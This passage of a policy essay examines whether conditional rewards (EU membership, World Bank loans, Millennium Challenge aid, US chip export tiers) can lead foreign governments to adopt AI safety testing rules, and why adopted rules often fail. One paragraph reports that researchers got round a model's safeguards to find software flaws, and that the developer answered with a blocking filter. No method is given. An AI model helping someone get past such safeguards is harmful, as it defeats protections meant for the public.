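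The candidates were also fairly rich and close to Western Europe, and might have become democratic anyway. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz tested this with data on 36 countries in Eastern Europe, the former Soviet Union and the Mediterranean. They compared what the EU offered each country between 1988 and 2000 with the country's political rights four years later, scored from 0 to 6, and controlled for income, life expectancy, trade with the EU and democratic neighbours.

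In a simple version of the analysis, countries with a credible offer of membership scored about 3.2 points higher than countries offered nothing tangible. Much of that gap reflects lasting differences between the countries, and when the analysis follows each country over time, the effect is about 1.2 points, still a fifth of the scale. Offers weaker than a credible association agreement had no consistent effect.

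The same version suggests that credibility matters more for smaller rewards. An association agreement had an effect of +0.59 when the offer was highly credible, but −0.57, which was not statistically significant, when credibility was low. Doubt made little difference for membership, which had an effect of 1.22 when the offer was credible and 1.08 when it was doubtful. Privileged access to chips or models is probably closer in value to an association agreement than to membership. If so, an AI promoter can't rely on the size of its offer to make up for doubts about whether it will keep its promises. However, the researchers judged credibility themselves, and the data end before some candidates had waited very long.

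Schimmelfennig and Scholtz predicted that the EU's Neighbourhood Policy, which offered closer ties without membership, would on average fail to promote democracy. Buscaneanu and Li (2023), in *The External Incentives Model Embedded*, later tested the model on five of the eastern neighbours: Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine. They found less democratic development where governments had more to lose at home from change, which supported the model. Events in Georgia since then show that a better offer may not outweigh such losses. The EU made Georgia a candidate in December 2023, and less than a year later the Georgian government shelved accession talks until 2028.

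### The same reward in the Western Balkans and Turkey

The EU also promised membership to the Western Balkans, and in 2005 it opened talks with Turkey. Its threat to exclude them was as believable as before. In 2016 the EU accounted for almost 75% of the Western Balkans' trade, and China and Russia for about 5% each. The region supplied only about 1% of the EU's imports. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier conclude, however, that the EU's promise of membership had become weaker.

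Turkey had the most reason to doubt that the EU would admit it. In surveys from 2005 to 2010, between 55% and 59% of EU citizens opposed its membership, and most did so whether or not it met the conditions. Austria and France said they would hold referendums. By 2017, vetoes, mostly from Cyprus and France, had frozen about half of the negotiating chapters. Turkey had reformed quickly after becoming a candidate in 1999, but progress slowed after 2005 and later reversed. Credibility may not fully explain this, because the ruling party had wanted the early reforms as a way to weaken the old secular establishment.

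Macedonia is a clearer case. It was an eager reformer and became a candidate for EU membership in 2005, but from 2009 Greece blocked the start of membership talks over the country's name. Macedonia's adoption of EU rules slowed from 2010, then sped up briefly in 2012 and 2013, when a way round the dispute seemed possible. The same prime minister, Nikola Gruevski, was in office throughout, so a change of government cannot explain the pattern.

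In 2019 Macedonia changed its name to North Macedonia to settle a dispute with Greece. France blocked its EU accession talks that October, and Bulgaria blocked them the following year over history and language. When the EU formally began the process in 2022, it made further progress depend on a constitutional amendment recognising the Bulgarian minority. The country had made a major concession for a promised reward and received little in return, and other candidates will have noticed.

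Complying was also harder domestically for governments in the region than it had been for those in Central Europe. Bosnia and Kosovo still had internal disputes over who governed what, and both would probably have struggled to comply even with a firm promise.

Researchers disagree about how consistently the EU applied its conditions. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier find that it largely rewarded countries in order of merit, with Croatia, the strongest performer, joining in 2013. Börzel and Grimm (2018), in *Building Good (Enough) Governance in Postconflict Societies & Areas of Limited Statehood*, find that it was not always consistent or credible. Both can be right, because the EU may rank candidates fairly and still leave all of them doubting that they will ever get in.

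In the journal version of their paper, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2019) add the criticism that their own model assumes generally favourable but unspecified background conditions. This is a reason for caution in applying the model to AI, since most of the countries concerned do not want to join anything the promoter belongs to.

### Lenders that paid anyway

In the 1980s and 1990s, the World Bank struggled to make its threats to withhold money believable. It paid structural adjustment loans in instalments so that it could hold back later ones if a government broke its promises. Estimates from the period, including those in *Aid and Power* (1991) by Paul Mosley, Jane Harrigan and John Toye, suggest that borrowers fully met between about half and two-thirds of the conditions. Yet the Bank eventually paid almost all the loans in full. The threat still had some force because the Bank often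 paid late, which could hurt a government short of foreign currency. But suppose a loan is worth 100 to a government and the reform costs it 30. If the government expects to get the money with a probability of 0.95 whatever it does, reform can raise that probability by at most 0.05, which is worth 5, too little to justify the reform.

Jakob Svensson has offered two explanations for why governments don't believe donors' threats to withhold aid. One, in his 2000 article, is that donors care about the poor. A donor announces that it will pay only for reform. If the government does not reform, the poor stay poor and need the money even more, so the donor pays anyway. The government foresees this and does not reform. One of Svensson's remedies is to hand part of the budget to an agency that cares less about poverty, which would make the threat believable.

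Svensson's *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done about It?* (2003) attributes the failure of conditional aid to how agencies budget. They usually set money aside for each country in advance. An official who then refuses to pay a government that missed its conditions can't easily give the money to one that performed better, and has to explain the unspent budget. Svensson proposed giving a group of countries a shared fund, divided by performance, so that paying a poor performer would leave less for the others.

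The best-known example comes from the economist Paul Collier's *The Failure of Conditionality* (1997). Over fifteen years, Kenya's government promised the World Bank the same agricultural reform four times in return for aid, and each time it undid the reform once it had the money. The Bank was paying for a promise that was easy to reverse, and it treated the reform as new when it made the next loan.

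Kenya also shows that donors could make an effective threat. In November 1991 they jointly suspended new aid over repression and corruption, and within weeks President Daniel arap Moi legalised opposition parties. The donors were adding to pressure from Kenyans who had been protesting for the same thing, and they were asking for a single act that everyone could see.

A country promoting AI safety standards would share some of the aid lenders' motives for delivering the reward even if the conditions aren't met. Chip companies want the sale, officials want a deal to announce, and both can argue that a refusal would send the customer to China. But chips have an advantage over aid money while they are scarce, because those refused to one country can go to another, much as money can in Svensson's shared fund. That advantage will disappear if production catches up with demand.

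### The chip tiers that the United States withdrew

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which came close to a worldwide system of conditional access to advanced chips. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could import the chips almost freely, and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could get almost none. Most other countries could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s through 2027, not counting small orders.

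A government in the middle tier could roughly double its ration by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. A company in that tier could qualify for a larger allowance if its data centres met American security standards. These conditions overlapped with the Seoul commitments on protecting model weights, but they didn't require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

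On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The interim rule of November 2026 formally repealed it, so the rule remained law for eighteen months after the government had said it would not enforce it.

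This was good news for most of the middle tier, because it removed a limit on them. But it rewarded governments that had waited. A country that had spent the spring negotiating an agreement to double its limit would have been bargaining over a limit that no longer existed. That same week, the United Arab Emirates bargained directly with the new president and reached a preliminary deal that, Reuters reported, could bring it 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, ten times the old multi-year limit. The licences came much more slowly. The lesson for other governments was that the next administration might offer more and ask for different things.

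### The order of June 2026

A year later the US government showed how quickly it can end access to a model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a small group of cyber-defence partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter cited national security but gave no details. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

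The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws. Anthropic still trained a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 went first to US organisations that the government had approved, while Anthropic was still discussing access for foreign partners. In late June OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

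In this episode, conditionality arguably worked well as a bargain between Washington and an American company. The government withdrew a benefit over a safety problem, the developer fixed the problem, and the benefit came back in less than three weeks. But foreign governments lost access through no act of their own, and they could have done nothing to restore it.

Britain's experience should worry other governments most. Its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, which is similar to the work a promoter might ask of a foreign government. When the prime minister's office asked for an exemption, the White House said there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The United States broke no bargain, because nobody had promised Britain access in return for testing,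 but its order treated Britain the same as countries that had done no testing. Cutting off everyone lowers q1 as well as q0, so a promoter that does this looks tough but gives no one a reason to comply.

Many politicians abroad concluded that they should depend less on American AI. A European Commission spokesman said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" and called for more technological sovereignty (*EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*, The Star, 2026). *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes proposals in India for a fund of 500 billion rupees a year and calls there to use open-source and Chinese models. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, said that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term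 but push allies away later (*The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, Nolan, 2026).

Most of this is still talk. The EU published its plan for technological sovereignty nine days before the order, and one critic called the plan "very feeble". But if even some of these projects succeed, the loss of credibility will also reduce leverage by giving targets better alternatives.

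### What a foreign government should infer

Some benefits are harder to withdraw than access to a closed model. When a benefit is easy to withdraw, the threat to withdraw it is more believable, but the promise to keep providing it is less so.

| Benefit | How the promoter can withdraw it | Promise | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on the developer's servers | Within hours | Weak | Strong |
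| Chips not yet delivered | By refusing or revoking a licence | Middling | Strong |
| Chips already installed | Barely, except by refusing replacements and new uses | Strong | Weak |
| Downloaded model weights | Not at all | Strong | None |

A government that wants to run hospitals or tax offices on the benefit should therefore prefer chips to model access, even if the quality is somewhat lower. It should also give less weight to promises that are likely to end sooner. Suppose the target bears the full cost of 30 at the start and expects the reward of 100 in five equal yearly parts. If it thinks there is a one-in-five chance each year, including the first, that the promoter will end access for good, it can expect only about 54% of the reward. With a firm threat and a durable promise, the promoter could beat any alternative worth up to 62.5. With this risk of losing access, the promoter can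 beat only an alternative worth up to about 30, even if the target can switch to it at no cost.

The one-in-five chance is only an illustration, because the record is too short for a real estimate. The Fable 5 order lasted less than three weeks, and the end of the Diffusion Rule loosened access. But American policy on access changed at least three times between January 2025 and November 2026, for reasons that had little to do with how well foreign governments managed AI risks. The closure of USAID, the US aid agency, in 2025 will have given aid recipients a similar impression. A cautious government would expect access to last only as long as it suited Washington, and would avoid making large concessions in advance.

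### Whether a promoter can tie its own hands

Supporters of conditional access can reply that a promoter could bind itself. In *The Hard Part Won't Be Exporting US AI*, Omaar argues that the United States should offer partners binding agreements that guarantee access to American AI even when politics changes. Such agreements would raise q1. But an unconditional guarantee would raise q0 just as much, so the guarantee would have to lapse when the partner stopped complying, and somebody would have to judge when that had happened.

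Legislation would be harder to undo than the Diffusion Rule, which one administration wrote and the next abandoned within months. Congress could entitle countries with a working evaluation regime to a fixed quantity of chips. But it would almost certainly leave the president an exception for national security, which was the ground for the June order. Law can also make a promise harder to keep, and so harder to believe, as it did with the EU's promise of membership. France amended its constitution in 2005 to require a referendum on future enlargements, and since 2008 parliament has been able to avoid one only with a three-fifths majority.

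Long contracts add little credibility if the seller is a company. Anthropic's customers had contracts, and the order overrode them all. The Next Web notes that the EU had to negotiate with the government that could switch the models off, not with the company that made them. A contract with the US government might be more credible, particularly if it set compensation for a withdrawal that the target did nothing to cause.

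Countries might promote a standard together in the hope that the deal would survive if one of them changed its mind. But the EU's promise of membership to the Western Balkans was weaker for having many countries behind it, 28 for much of the process, because each could veto it. Greece did so over Macedonia's name, which had nothing to do with the membership criteria. A coalition makes a promise safer only if its members must agree before withdrawing the reward, whereas the EU required agreement before granting it. The United States can stop most chip sales alone because its export rules apply to American technology abroad. Dutch, Japanese or Taiwanese signatures on an agreement would not change that unless Washington gave up its power to act alone, which it has shown no sign of wanting to do.

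The EU had more success with small rewards that came quickly. Croatia cooperated when the EU made the start of membership talks conditional on help with the arrest of Ante Gotovina, a general wanted by the war crimes tribunal. In 2011 the EU told Serbia that it had to hold talks with Kosovo to move toward membership. Serbia complied, and the Commission promptly recommended it for candidate status. Offers of visa-free travel worked similarly across the region. All these demands were politically painful, but the rewards were clear and the governments expected to be in office when they arrived.

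Rewarding compliance in stages suits an evaluation regime because most of the regime's costs recur. A promoter could issue each year's chip licences after receiving that year's test results, so neither side would lose much if the other withdrew. The target would still have to build the institute and train its staff before it received any licences, and a doubtful promise is least likely to persuade it to bear these initial costs.

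## Ownership: whether outsiders can create reform, and whether it lasts

A government that already wants a rule needs little trust in the promoter, because even a small or doubtful reward is enough to persuade it. Aid agencies call this domestic support "ownership", and they have often blamed its absence when their programmes failed. If they are right, a promoter of AI standards should focus less on the size of its offer and more on finding governments that already want the standard.

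### Telling whether a government owns a reform

Ownership easily becomes a circular explanation when people judge whether a government owned a reform by whether the reform lasted. Buiter (2004), in *Country Ownership*, calls the claim that programmes fail without ownership true but "not very enlightening", since it means only that a programme fails when the people it depends on won't cooperate. Buiter, then chief economist of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, found four meanings in use: the country wrote the programme, agrees with its aims, believes it will achieve them, or carries it out. In the last sense, ownership can't explain why a country carried out a reform, because owning the reform just means carrying it out.

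Talking about ownership by "the country" is also a problem, because people within a country want opposite things. Cramer (2002), in *Own Up! Does Anyone Out There Have a Decent Theory of Ownership?*, adds that the idea of ownership is convenient for donors, who can blame a failure on a lack of ownership when the policy itself may have been wrong.

In 2001 the IMF defined ownership as officials' "willing assumption of responsibility" for a programme that they think is achievable and in the country's interest. Willingness is hard to observe, and parliamentary votes can be a misleading sign of it. Konstantinidis and Reinsberg, in *Government Ownership of IFI Conditionality Programs*, describe Greece's third bailout in July 2015. It had the support of 222 of 300 members of parliament, but the prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, said he was signing a text he did not believe in. Greece still reached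 the end of the programme in 2018, so a government that is desperate enough may carry out much of a programme that it doesn't own.

Konstantinidis and Reinsberg propose comparing what a country did under a programme with what it would have done without one, estimated from a weighted average of similar countries. The smaller the difference, the more the government owned the reform. This measure avoids the circularity, but nobody can calculate it until the country has acted, which is too late for a promoter deciding whom to approach.

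A promoter needs signs of ownership that it can see beforehand. Cramer cites four from a 1993 study by Johnson and Wasty: who took the initiative, how convinced officials are, whether leaders commit themselves publicly, and whether they try to win wider support. For an AI testing law, the promoter could check whether the government had drafted anything before the offer of chips, whether it pays for the testing institute from its own budget, and whether anyone outside government has asked for the law. Speeches take little effort, so the budget is probably the best of these signs. A government could pass all these checks and still abandon the law, so the claim that owned reforms last could turn out to be false.

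Ownership can also develop during negotiations. *Is Policy Ownership An Operational Concept?* (Boughton and Mourmouras, 2002) distinguishes governments that come to accept a negotiated compromise as their own from those that accept it only for the money.

### What decided the fate of World Bank loans

The best-known evidence that ownership matters comes from Dollar and Svensson (2000), *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* They started with 272 World Bank adjustment loans that ended between 1980 and 1995, and had nearly complete data on 182. The Bank's evaluation department, which reports to its board rather than its managers, had judged 65 of those 182 (36%) to be failures. The evaluators asked whether the reform had happened, for example whether trade had become freer, so a government could meet many minor conditions and still fail.

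| Average for each group | 117 successes | 65 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Elected governments | 50.4% | 32.3% |
| Government crises during the reform | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Staff weeks preparing the loan | 141 | 128 |
| Staff weeks supervising it | 69 | 101 |
| Number of conditions | 45 | 44 |
| Size of loan | $160 million | $153 million |

The percentages in the first row imply that about 74% of loans to elected governments succeeded, compared with 57% of loans to unelected ones. Loans were also less likely to succeed where crises were frequent, where ethnic divisions were deep and, up to a point, where the leader had been in power longer. Dollar and Svensson estimated that, other things being equal, a newly elected government had a 95% chance of success and an authoritarian leader in power for 13 years had about a 65% chance. The number of conditions and the size of the loan made almost no difference.

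Failed reforms received nearly 50% more supervision than successful ones because the Bank sent more staff to rescue reforms that ran into trouble. The difference is therefore not evidence that supervision caused the failures.

The Bank allocates staff time partly in response to how a reform is going, which makes the effect of supervision hard to isolate. Dollar and Svensson therefore looked at differences in staff time that arose for other reasons. The Bank spends more time, for instance, on large loans, poor countries and countries with small populations. In their data, these features had no relationship with success once they took politics into account. They found no sign that loans given extra staff time for such reasons did better, and the same was true of preparation. They concluded that the role of donors is "to identify reformers not to create them".

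Zambia is Dollar and Svensson's main example. In the 1980s the World Bank made four adjustment loans to Zambia, totaling $212 million, and the evaluators judged three of them failures. Dollar and Svensson think the Bank could have predicted this because the government was unelected, had long been in power and ruled an ethnically divided country.

The study supports the conclusion less firmly than its fame suggests. Political factors alone correctly predicted the results of 75% of the loans, but guessing "success" every time would have been right for about 64%. One of the predictors, the number of government crises, covers the years of the reform, so the Bank could not have known it when it approved the loan. The finding on supervision is also imprecise. After the correction, the estimated harm shrank by more than a third, but its margin of error nearly tripled, and the data no longer rule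 out a large effect in either direction.

Dollar and Svensson acknowledge a bigger limitation, which is that every government in their data had a loan, so they could not compare reforms that had outside money with reforms that had none. They mention the economist Jeffrey Sachs's view that money helped committed reformers keep public support, but their results cannot test it. Easterly (2004) came closer to testing the effect of the loans and found that repeated adjustment lending had no positive effect on policies or growth.

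The data also don't show what would happen if the lender refused to pay. The World Bank cancelled less than 2% of the money it had promised Zambia, although most of the reforms failed. Dollar and Svensson therefore found only that more conditions and more staff don't produce reform when the government expects the money anyway. Their finding leaves open whether a credible threat to withhold the money could. EU candidates adopted many rules once they believed that membership depended on them.

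### Rewarding governments that have already reformed

If donors cannot create reformers, they can at least stop paying governments that only promise to reform. The most thorough trial of this policy, called selectivity, was at the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US aid agency announced by President George W. Bush in 2002 and opened in 2004. The MCC scored poor countries on 16 indicators from outside sources, in three categories (governance, health and education, and economic freedom). To qualify, a country had to score above the median for its income group on control of corruption and on at least half the indicators in each category.

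The reward was large. By early 2010 the MCC had signed programmes with 20 countries. In eight of them, the programme was worth more than a fifth of what all donors together had promised over the previous five years, and in Lesotho it was worth 23% of GDP.

Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher (2011), in *Does Conditionality Work?*, tested whether the prospect of this money led governments to reduce corruption. They compared 14 countries just below the median on corruption with 48 others, expecting the strongest effect in the 14 because those countries had a realistic chance of crossing the median. On an index from −2.5 to 2.5, where higher is better, the 14 countries' average fell by 0.12 between 2000 and 2002, then rose by 0.09 over the next two years, an improvement in trend of 0.21. The trend in the other countries worsened by 0.07, so the estimated effect, which is the difference between the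 two changes, is 0.28.

That is a sizeable effect for money that nobody had yet received. But the 14 countries scored −0.82 in 2004, slightly worse than their −0.79 in 2000, so part of the gain may have been a recovery from a bad period. The index also relies on the opinions of experts and businesses about how corrupt a country is, and those opinions may have responded to announcements. VoxEU's *Fighting corruption through performance based aid* reports that the effect weakened considerably when every country below the median was counted as having an incentive. Governments far below the median may have seen no point in trying.

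The effect also faded as the MCC turned out to have less money than the $5 billion a year first proposed, and to be slow to pay it out. An earlier study by Johnson and Zajonc found that candidate countries improved about 25% more indicators after the announcement than before. The study used very little data, and the USAID Office of Inspector General (2018) notes that the researchers did not consider it conclusive.

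Brookings' *Where has the Millennium Challenge Corporation succeeded and failed to incentivize reform* uses a dataset of 14,000 observations and finds that 45 of 118 countries responded in some way to the MCC's criteria between 2004 and 2010. The most useful finding for a promoter of AI standards is that the criteria worked best where the president or prime minister had shown interest in meeting them and had given a team of officials the authority to make changes. Those officials could use the prospect of a grant against domestic opponents. Governments that regularly voted with the United States at the UN were less likely to reform, probably because they expected American money anyway.

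Selectivity rewarded governments that already had good policies, but it also led some others to change theirs in order to qualify. It seems to have done this by helping people who already wanted reform, mostly in countries close to qualifying. Because the MCC uses medians, a country can improve and still miss out if the countries it is compared with improve faster. A promoter of AI safety standards could avoid this problem by setting a fixed requirement, such as a list of tests that a national institute must be able to run.

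For a scorecard to keep encouraging reform, aid also has to keep depending on the scores. Devex's *Millennium Challenge Corporation changes country selection criteria* reports that the MCC loosened some of its main criteria in November 2025, notably the one on corruption. The MCC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) describes partners as countries that meet its criteria and "align with U.S. interests". If alignment can make up for a poor score, friendly governments again have less reason to reform.

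### Conditions that a willing government wants

Some governments welcome conditions on reforms they already favour. Governments in small island states, for example, could then blame the donor for the reform. Drazen's *Conditionality and Ownership in IMF Lending* traces this to conflict between a reformist government and domestic groups that oppose the reform. A condition can also protect the reform from the government's successors. Dollar and Svensson compare this protection with joining the World Trade Organization, which makes it harder for a country to resume protecting favoured industries. They think this protection is the best justification for conditional loans, because private investors may believe that a policy will last if reversing it would be expensive.

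Investors will take an adjustment loan as evidence that a government is serious about reform only if lenders are strict. The World Bank usually paid even when reforms failed, so investors could learn little from its loans about a government's commitment.

The protection also shrinks as the reward is paid out, and it ends when nothing is left to withhold. Suppose the reward of 100 is paid in five equal yearly parts, with a firm threat and no alternative, and a new government would gain 30 by repealing the rule. After three payments, 40 remains, and the government would lose 0.8 × 40 = 32 by repealing the rule, so it keeps it. After the fourth payment, it would lose only 16, so it repeals the rule. Buiter says the hardest part of designing a programme is making reforms irreversible, because most incentives expire.

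Yearly chip licences would let a promoter of AI standards keep its leverage for longer. Without them, it has to hope that enough people in the country want the rule for themselves by the time the payments end.

### What new EU members kept after joining

Eastern enlargement tests that hope on a large scale. The countries that joined the EU in 2004 and 2007 received the whole reward, membership, on the day they joined, so the EU could no longer withhold it. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier had expected them to comply less afterwards.

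This mostly didn't happen with single market law. Between 2008 and 2015, the European Commission sent most of the new members fewer formal warnings for breaking EU law than it sent most of the old ones. Poland was the main exception. Studies of how governments applied EU law did not find a worse record in the newer members either, although critics had suspected that these countries copied it into their statute books and ignored it in practice. Epstein and Sedelmeier (2008) also found in *Beyond conditionality* that outside influence lasted longer than predicted in some policy areas.

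Democratic rules fared much worse in Hungary and Poland, though both countries had met the EU's democratic conditions before joining. After 2010 Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary rewrote the constitution, forced many senior judges into early retirement and put much of the media under its allies' control. From 2015 Poland's Law and Justice party took over the constitutional court and set up a system for disciplining judges.

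Part of the explanation is that the EU can enforce its single-market rules but could hardly enforce its democratic ones. The Commission can take a government that breaks market rules to the EU's court, which can impose fines. The EU can suspend a member's rights for breaching democratic rules only if every other member state first agrees that the breach is serious and persistent. Hungary and Poland each promised to veto any such step against the other. The EU later used its budget as a stronger instrument, freezing billions of euros for both countries, but by then their governments had already made most of the changes.

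Market rules and judicial independence also had different defenders. Companies that sell across Europe lose money if their country's products no longer meet European standards, and they have direct access to ministers. Independent courts had many supporters in Poland, some of whom demonstrated for years, but the governing party gained directly from weakening the courts. Voters removed it from power in October 2023. It is unclear how much of the compliance with market rules came from fines and how much from business interests, since the two nearly always push governments in the same direction.

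Rules on testing AI models look more like product standards than like democratic rules. But nobody promoting them has a court that can fine a foreign government, so the rules would depend more on people within the adopting country to defend them.

### Guatemala's anti-impunity commission

In an unusually direct attempt to bind itself, Guatemala's government agreed with the UN in 2006 to set up an international commission, known by its Spanish initials CICIG, to investigate criminal networks inside the state. The commission was funded by foreign donors and independent of the government, but it had to work with Guatemalan prosecutors to bring cases. Its mandate ran for two years at a time, and the president could choose not to renew it.

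In April 2015 the commission and the prosecutors exposed a huge customs fraud. President Otto Pérez Molina had been reluctant to renew the commission's mandate, but a week later he renewed it under pressure from the United States and the Guatemalan public. Large demonstrations continued all summer. In September Pérez Molina resigned and went to jail.

The next president, Jimmy Morales, had campaigned against corruption and at first supported the commission. Then it began to investigate members of his family and the financing of his campaign. In August 2017 Morales tried to expel the commission's head, Iván Velásquez, but the constitutional court stopped him. A year later Morales announced that he would not renew the commission's mandate, and it closed in September 2019. In 2021 the attorney general dismissed the prosecutor who had led the unit working with the commission, and the prosecutor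 fled the country.

The commission ended even though polls put its approval at around 70%. President Morales, many members of Congress and some of the business leaders it had investigated wanted it gone, and together they controlled the decision. Morales also had little to fear from Washington. The US government had been one of the commission's main supporters, but it objected only mildly when he turned against the commission. Guatemala had recently followed the United States in moving its embassy to Jerusalem, and Morales may have made the same calculation as the governments that voted with Washington at the UN.

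The renewal clause made all of this easier, because Morales could wait for the commission's mandate to run out instead of passing a law to abolish it.

### Ukraine's nine days in July 2025

Foreign conditions also played a large part in creating Ukraine's anti-corruption agencies. After the 2014 revolution, the IMF and the EU required Ukraine to set up a National Anti-Corruption Bureau and a specialised prosecutor's office to take its cases to court. The IMF offered money in return, and the EU offered visa-free travel. Ukrainian campaigners had wanted these agencies too. Ten years later, the government tried to take away their independence but gave up within nine days.

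On 21 July 2025 the security service carried out dozens of searches of the bureau's staff and accused some of them of links with Russia. The next day parliament voted by 263 to 13 for a law that put both agencies under the prosecutor general, a political appointee. Its supporters had added the clauses late to a bill about missing persons. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed it that evening, as crowds gathered in Kyiv and other cities for the largest protests against the government since Russia's full-scale invasion.

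On the day of the vote, the EU's enlargement commissioner called it a serious step back, and on 23 July the president of the Commission asked Zelensky for an explanation. Zelensky promised a new bill that day and sent it to parliament on 24 July. On 31 July parliament restored the agencies' independence by 331 votes to none, and he signed the new law within hours.

Zelensky submitted his bill on 24 July, the day before the Commission announced that it would hold back about €1.5 billion of a €4.5 billion payment, so the dates don't fit the accounts that credit this cut for the bill. The Commission also said that the cut concerned other reforms that Ukraine had failed to complete on time. Zelensky much more likely feared losing money and progress towards EU membership later on, when Ukraine could not pay for the war without European help. The protests and the foreign criticism began on the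 same day, so nobody can say whether either would have been enough alone.

The agencies were clearly functioning. In November the bureau revealed an alleged $100 million kickback scheme at the state nuclear company. Two ministers lost their jobs over it, and Zelensky's chief of staff later resigned.

Ukraine complicates the claim that outsiders cannot create reformers. Foreign conditions helped create its anti-corruption agencies, and staff, journalists and civic groups then had ten years to become attached to them. Guatemala's anti-corruption commission also had defenders and lasted twelve years. But Morales could end it by letting its mandate expire, whereas Zelensky had to change the law in public to weaken Ukraine's agencies. Zelensky also depended on foreign governments that cared about the result, while Morales's most important ally was losing interest.

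### Who would defend an AI testing law

Most people have met a corrupt official, but very few have thought about whether a language model can help someone make a virus, so the public is unlikely to protest to save an AI safety institute. The institute would have to rely on organised groups that benefit from it, and each of them would have reservations.

| Group | Why it might want frontier safety rules | Where its support might stop |
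|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Staff, budget and authority | They have little influence until the institute exists |
| Security services | Knowing which models help with cyberattacks or weapons | They would want secret results and exemptions for their own systems |
| Banks | Fewer AI-assisted frauds and break-ins | They could buy tested models and leave the law to others |
| Researchers | Funding, and concern about the risks | Some would oppose limits on publishing model weights |
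| Developers that export | Rivals at home would have to pay for the tests they already run for foreign markets | They would resist anything stricter than the foreign rules |

Exporting developers are the nearest equivalent to the companies that defended single-market law. Once a firm tests its models so it can sell in Europe, a similar law at home costs it little and may hurt its competitors. This requires firms that export, because a developer that sells mainly to its own government and public would see only the cost.

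Security services are probably the most powerful group on the list. Their support would protect an institute from budget cuts, but it could also lead the institute to share nothing with foreigners. If a promoter mainly wants results it can compare across countries, its strongest ally might oppose sharing them.

AI safety standards would burden developers that have to delay a release, data centres that lose customers unwilling to answer questions, and industry ministries that have promised a national champion. These groups are few, well organised and easy to identify. The main benefit, a smaller chance of a catastrophe, would go to everyone in the world, including people who cannot vote in the country that adopts the standards. This is a poor basis for ownership, so the promoter may do better to stress local benefits, such as protecting banks or finding weaknesses in government software.

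Early enthusiasm could mislead the promoter. Morales supported Guatemala's commission until it investigated him, and an AI institute that has never found a serious problem has not yet given anyone a reason to attack it. Its support will be tested when it tells an important domestic company not to release a model. An institute that already had a permanent legal basis and its own budget would be safer then than one whose mandate a minister had to renew every two years.

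Selectivity has a drawback for AI that it did not have for aid. A donor that refuses to lend to an unpromising government keeps its money and loses only the chance to help. A promoter that works only with willing governments would leave models untested in other countries, and those models could harm people anywhere. This matters little in a country that only uses models built elsewhere. If an unwilling government's country has its own frontier developers, the promoter would have to look for allies outside the government, perhaps among exporters, banks or scientists.

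## Practice: when adopted rules change nothing

Even a government that wants a rule may adopt it and never apply it. This is hard for the rule's promoters to notice, because unchanged conduct doesn't make the news the way a new law does.

There are three common reasons an adopted rule changes nothing. The government may have deceived the rule's promoter and never intended to apply it. Officials may be willing to apply the rule but lack the staff, money or skills. Or the rule may not fit the problem, so officials could follow it exactly and still achieve little.

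These failures look alike from abroad, since each leaves a statute, an office and few results. But a remedy for one can make another worse. Withholding money puts pressure on a deceitful government, but it also weakens an agency that is short of staff. Training helps that agency, but it gives a deceitful government another way to appear compliant. Neither remedy helps if the rule is wrong for the country.

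The pattern of failure can suggest why an adopted rule changes nothing. An agency that merely lacks staff should struggle with all its cases, including those the government wants it to win. If it prosecutes the president's rivals but never his ministers, staffing is probably not the main problem. If officials have done everything the rule requires and the problem remains, the rule is more likely to be a poor fit.

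### How institutions survive without working

*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) explains how governments can spend decades on reform, with donors' help, and still be barely able to carry out their own policies. To survive, a public body has to persuade others that it deserves money and authority, either by producing results or by resembling a body that works well elsewhere. Results are slow and uncertain. If funders accept resemblance instead, copying is the sensible choice for managers, and their staff do best by following procedure and taking no risks. The paper calls this isomorphic mimicry ("isomorphic" means having the same shape).

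Because a new agency looks like its foreign model, governments and donors expect it to do the same job before its staff have learned how. Pritchett and colleagues call this premature load bearing. The agency fails and loses political support it might have kept by starting with simpler tasks.

Donors usually respond with a better policy, more training, more money or a separate unit to run their own project. Each response is easy to defend, but none changes what the agency has to do to survive. Donors also have to show their superiors results each year. They can count laws passed and training sessions held in that time, but a working court may take a decade to build. The recipient therefore gets credit, and often the next grant, for the easiest part of the reform.

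In the Solomon Islands, a foreign mission helped restore order after the violence of the early 2000s. Its showpieces were a modern jail and courthouse costing millions of dollars. Officials used the courthouse twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases grew. Mozambique's problem looks more like poor fit. The country adopted budget laws and a payments system that compared well with those of almost any African country, but on a standard assessment it averaged a B for changes on paper and a C for practice. Officials said nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

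Pritchett and colleagues also estimated how long weak states would take to reach Singapore's level of capability if they kept improving at their average pace since independence. For the 15 weakest, the average was 672 years. The figure shows that their progress has been close to zero, but it is a poor forecast because countries do not improve at a constant rate.

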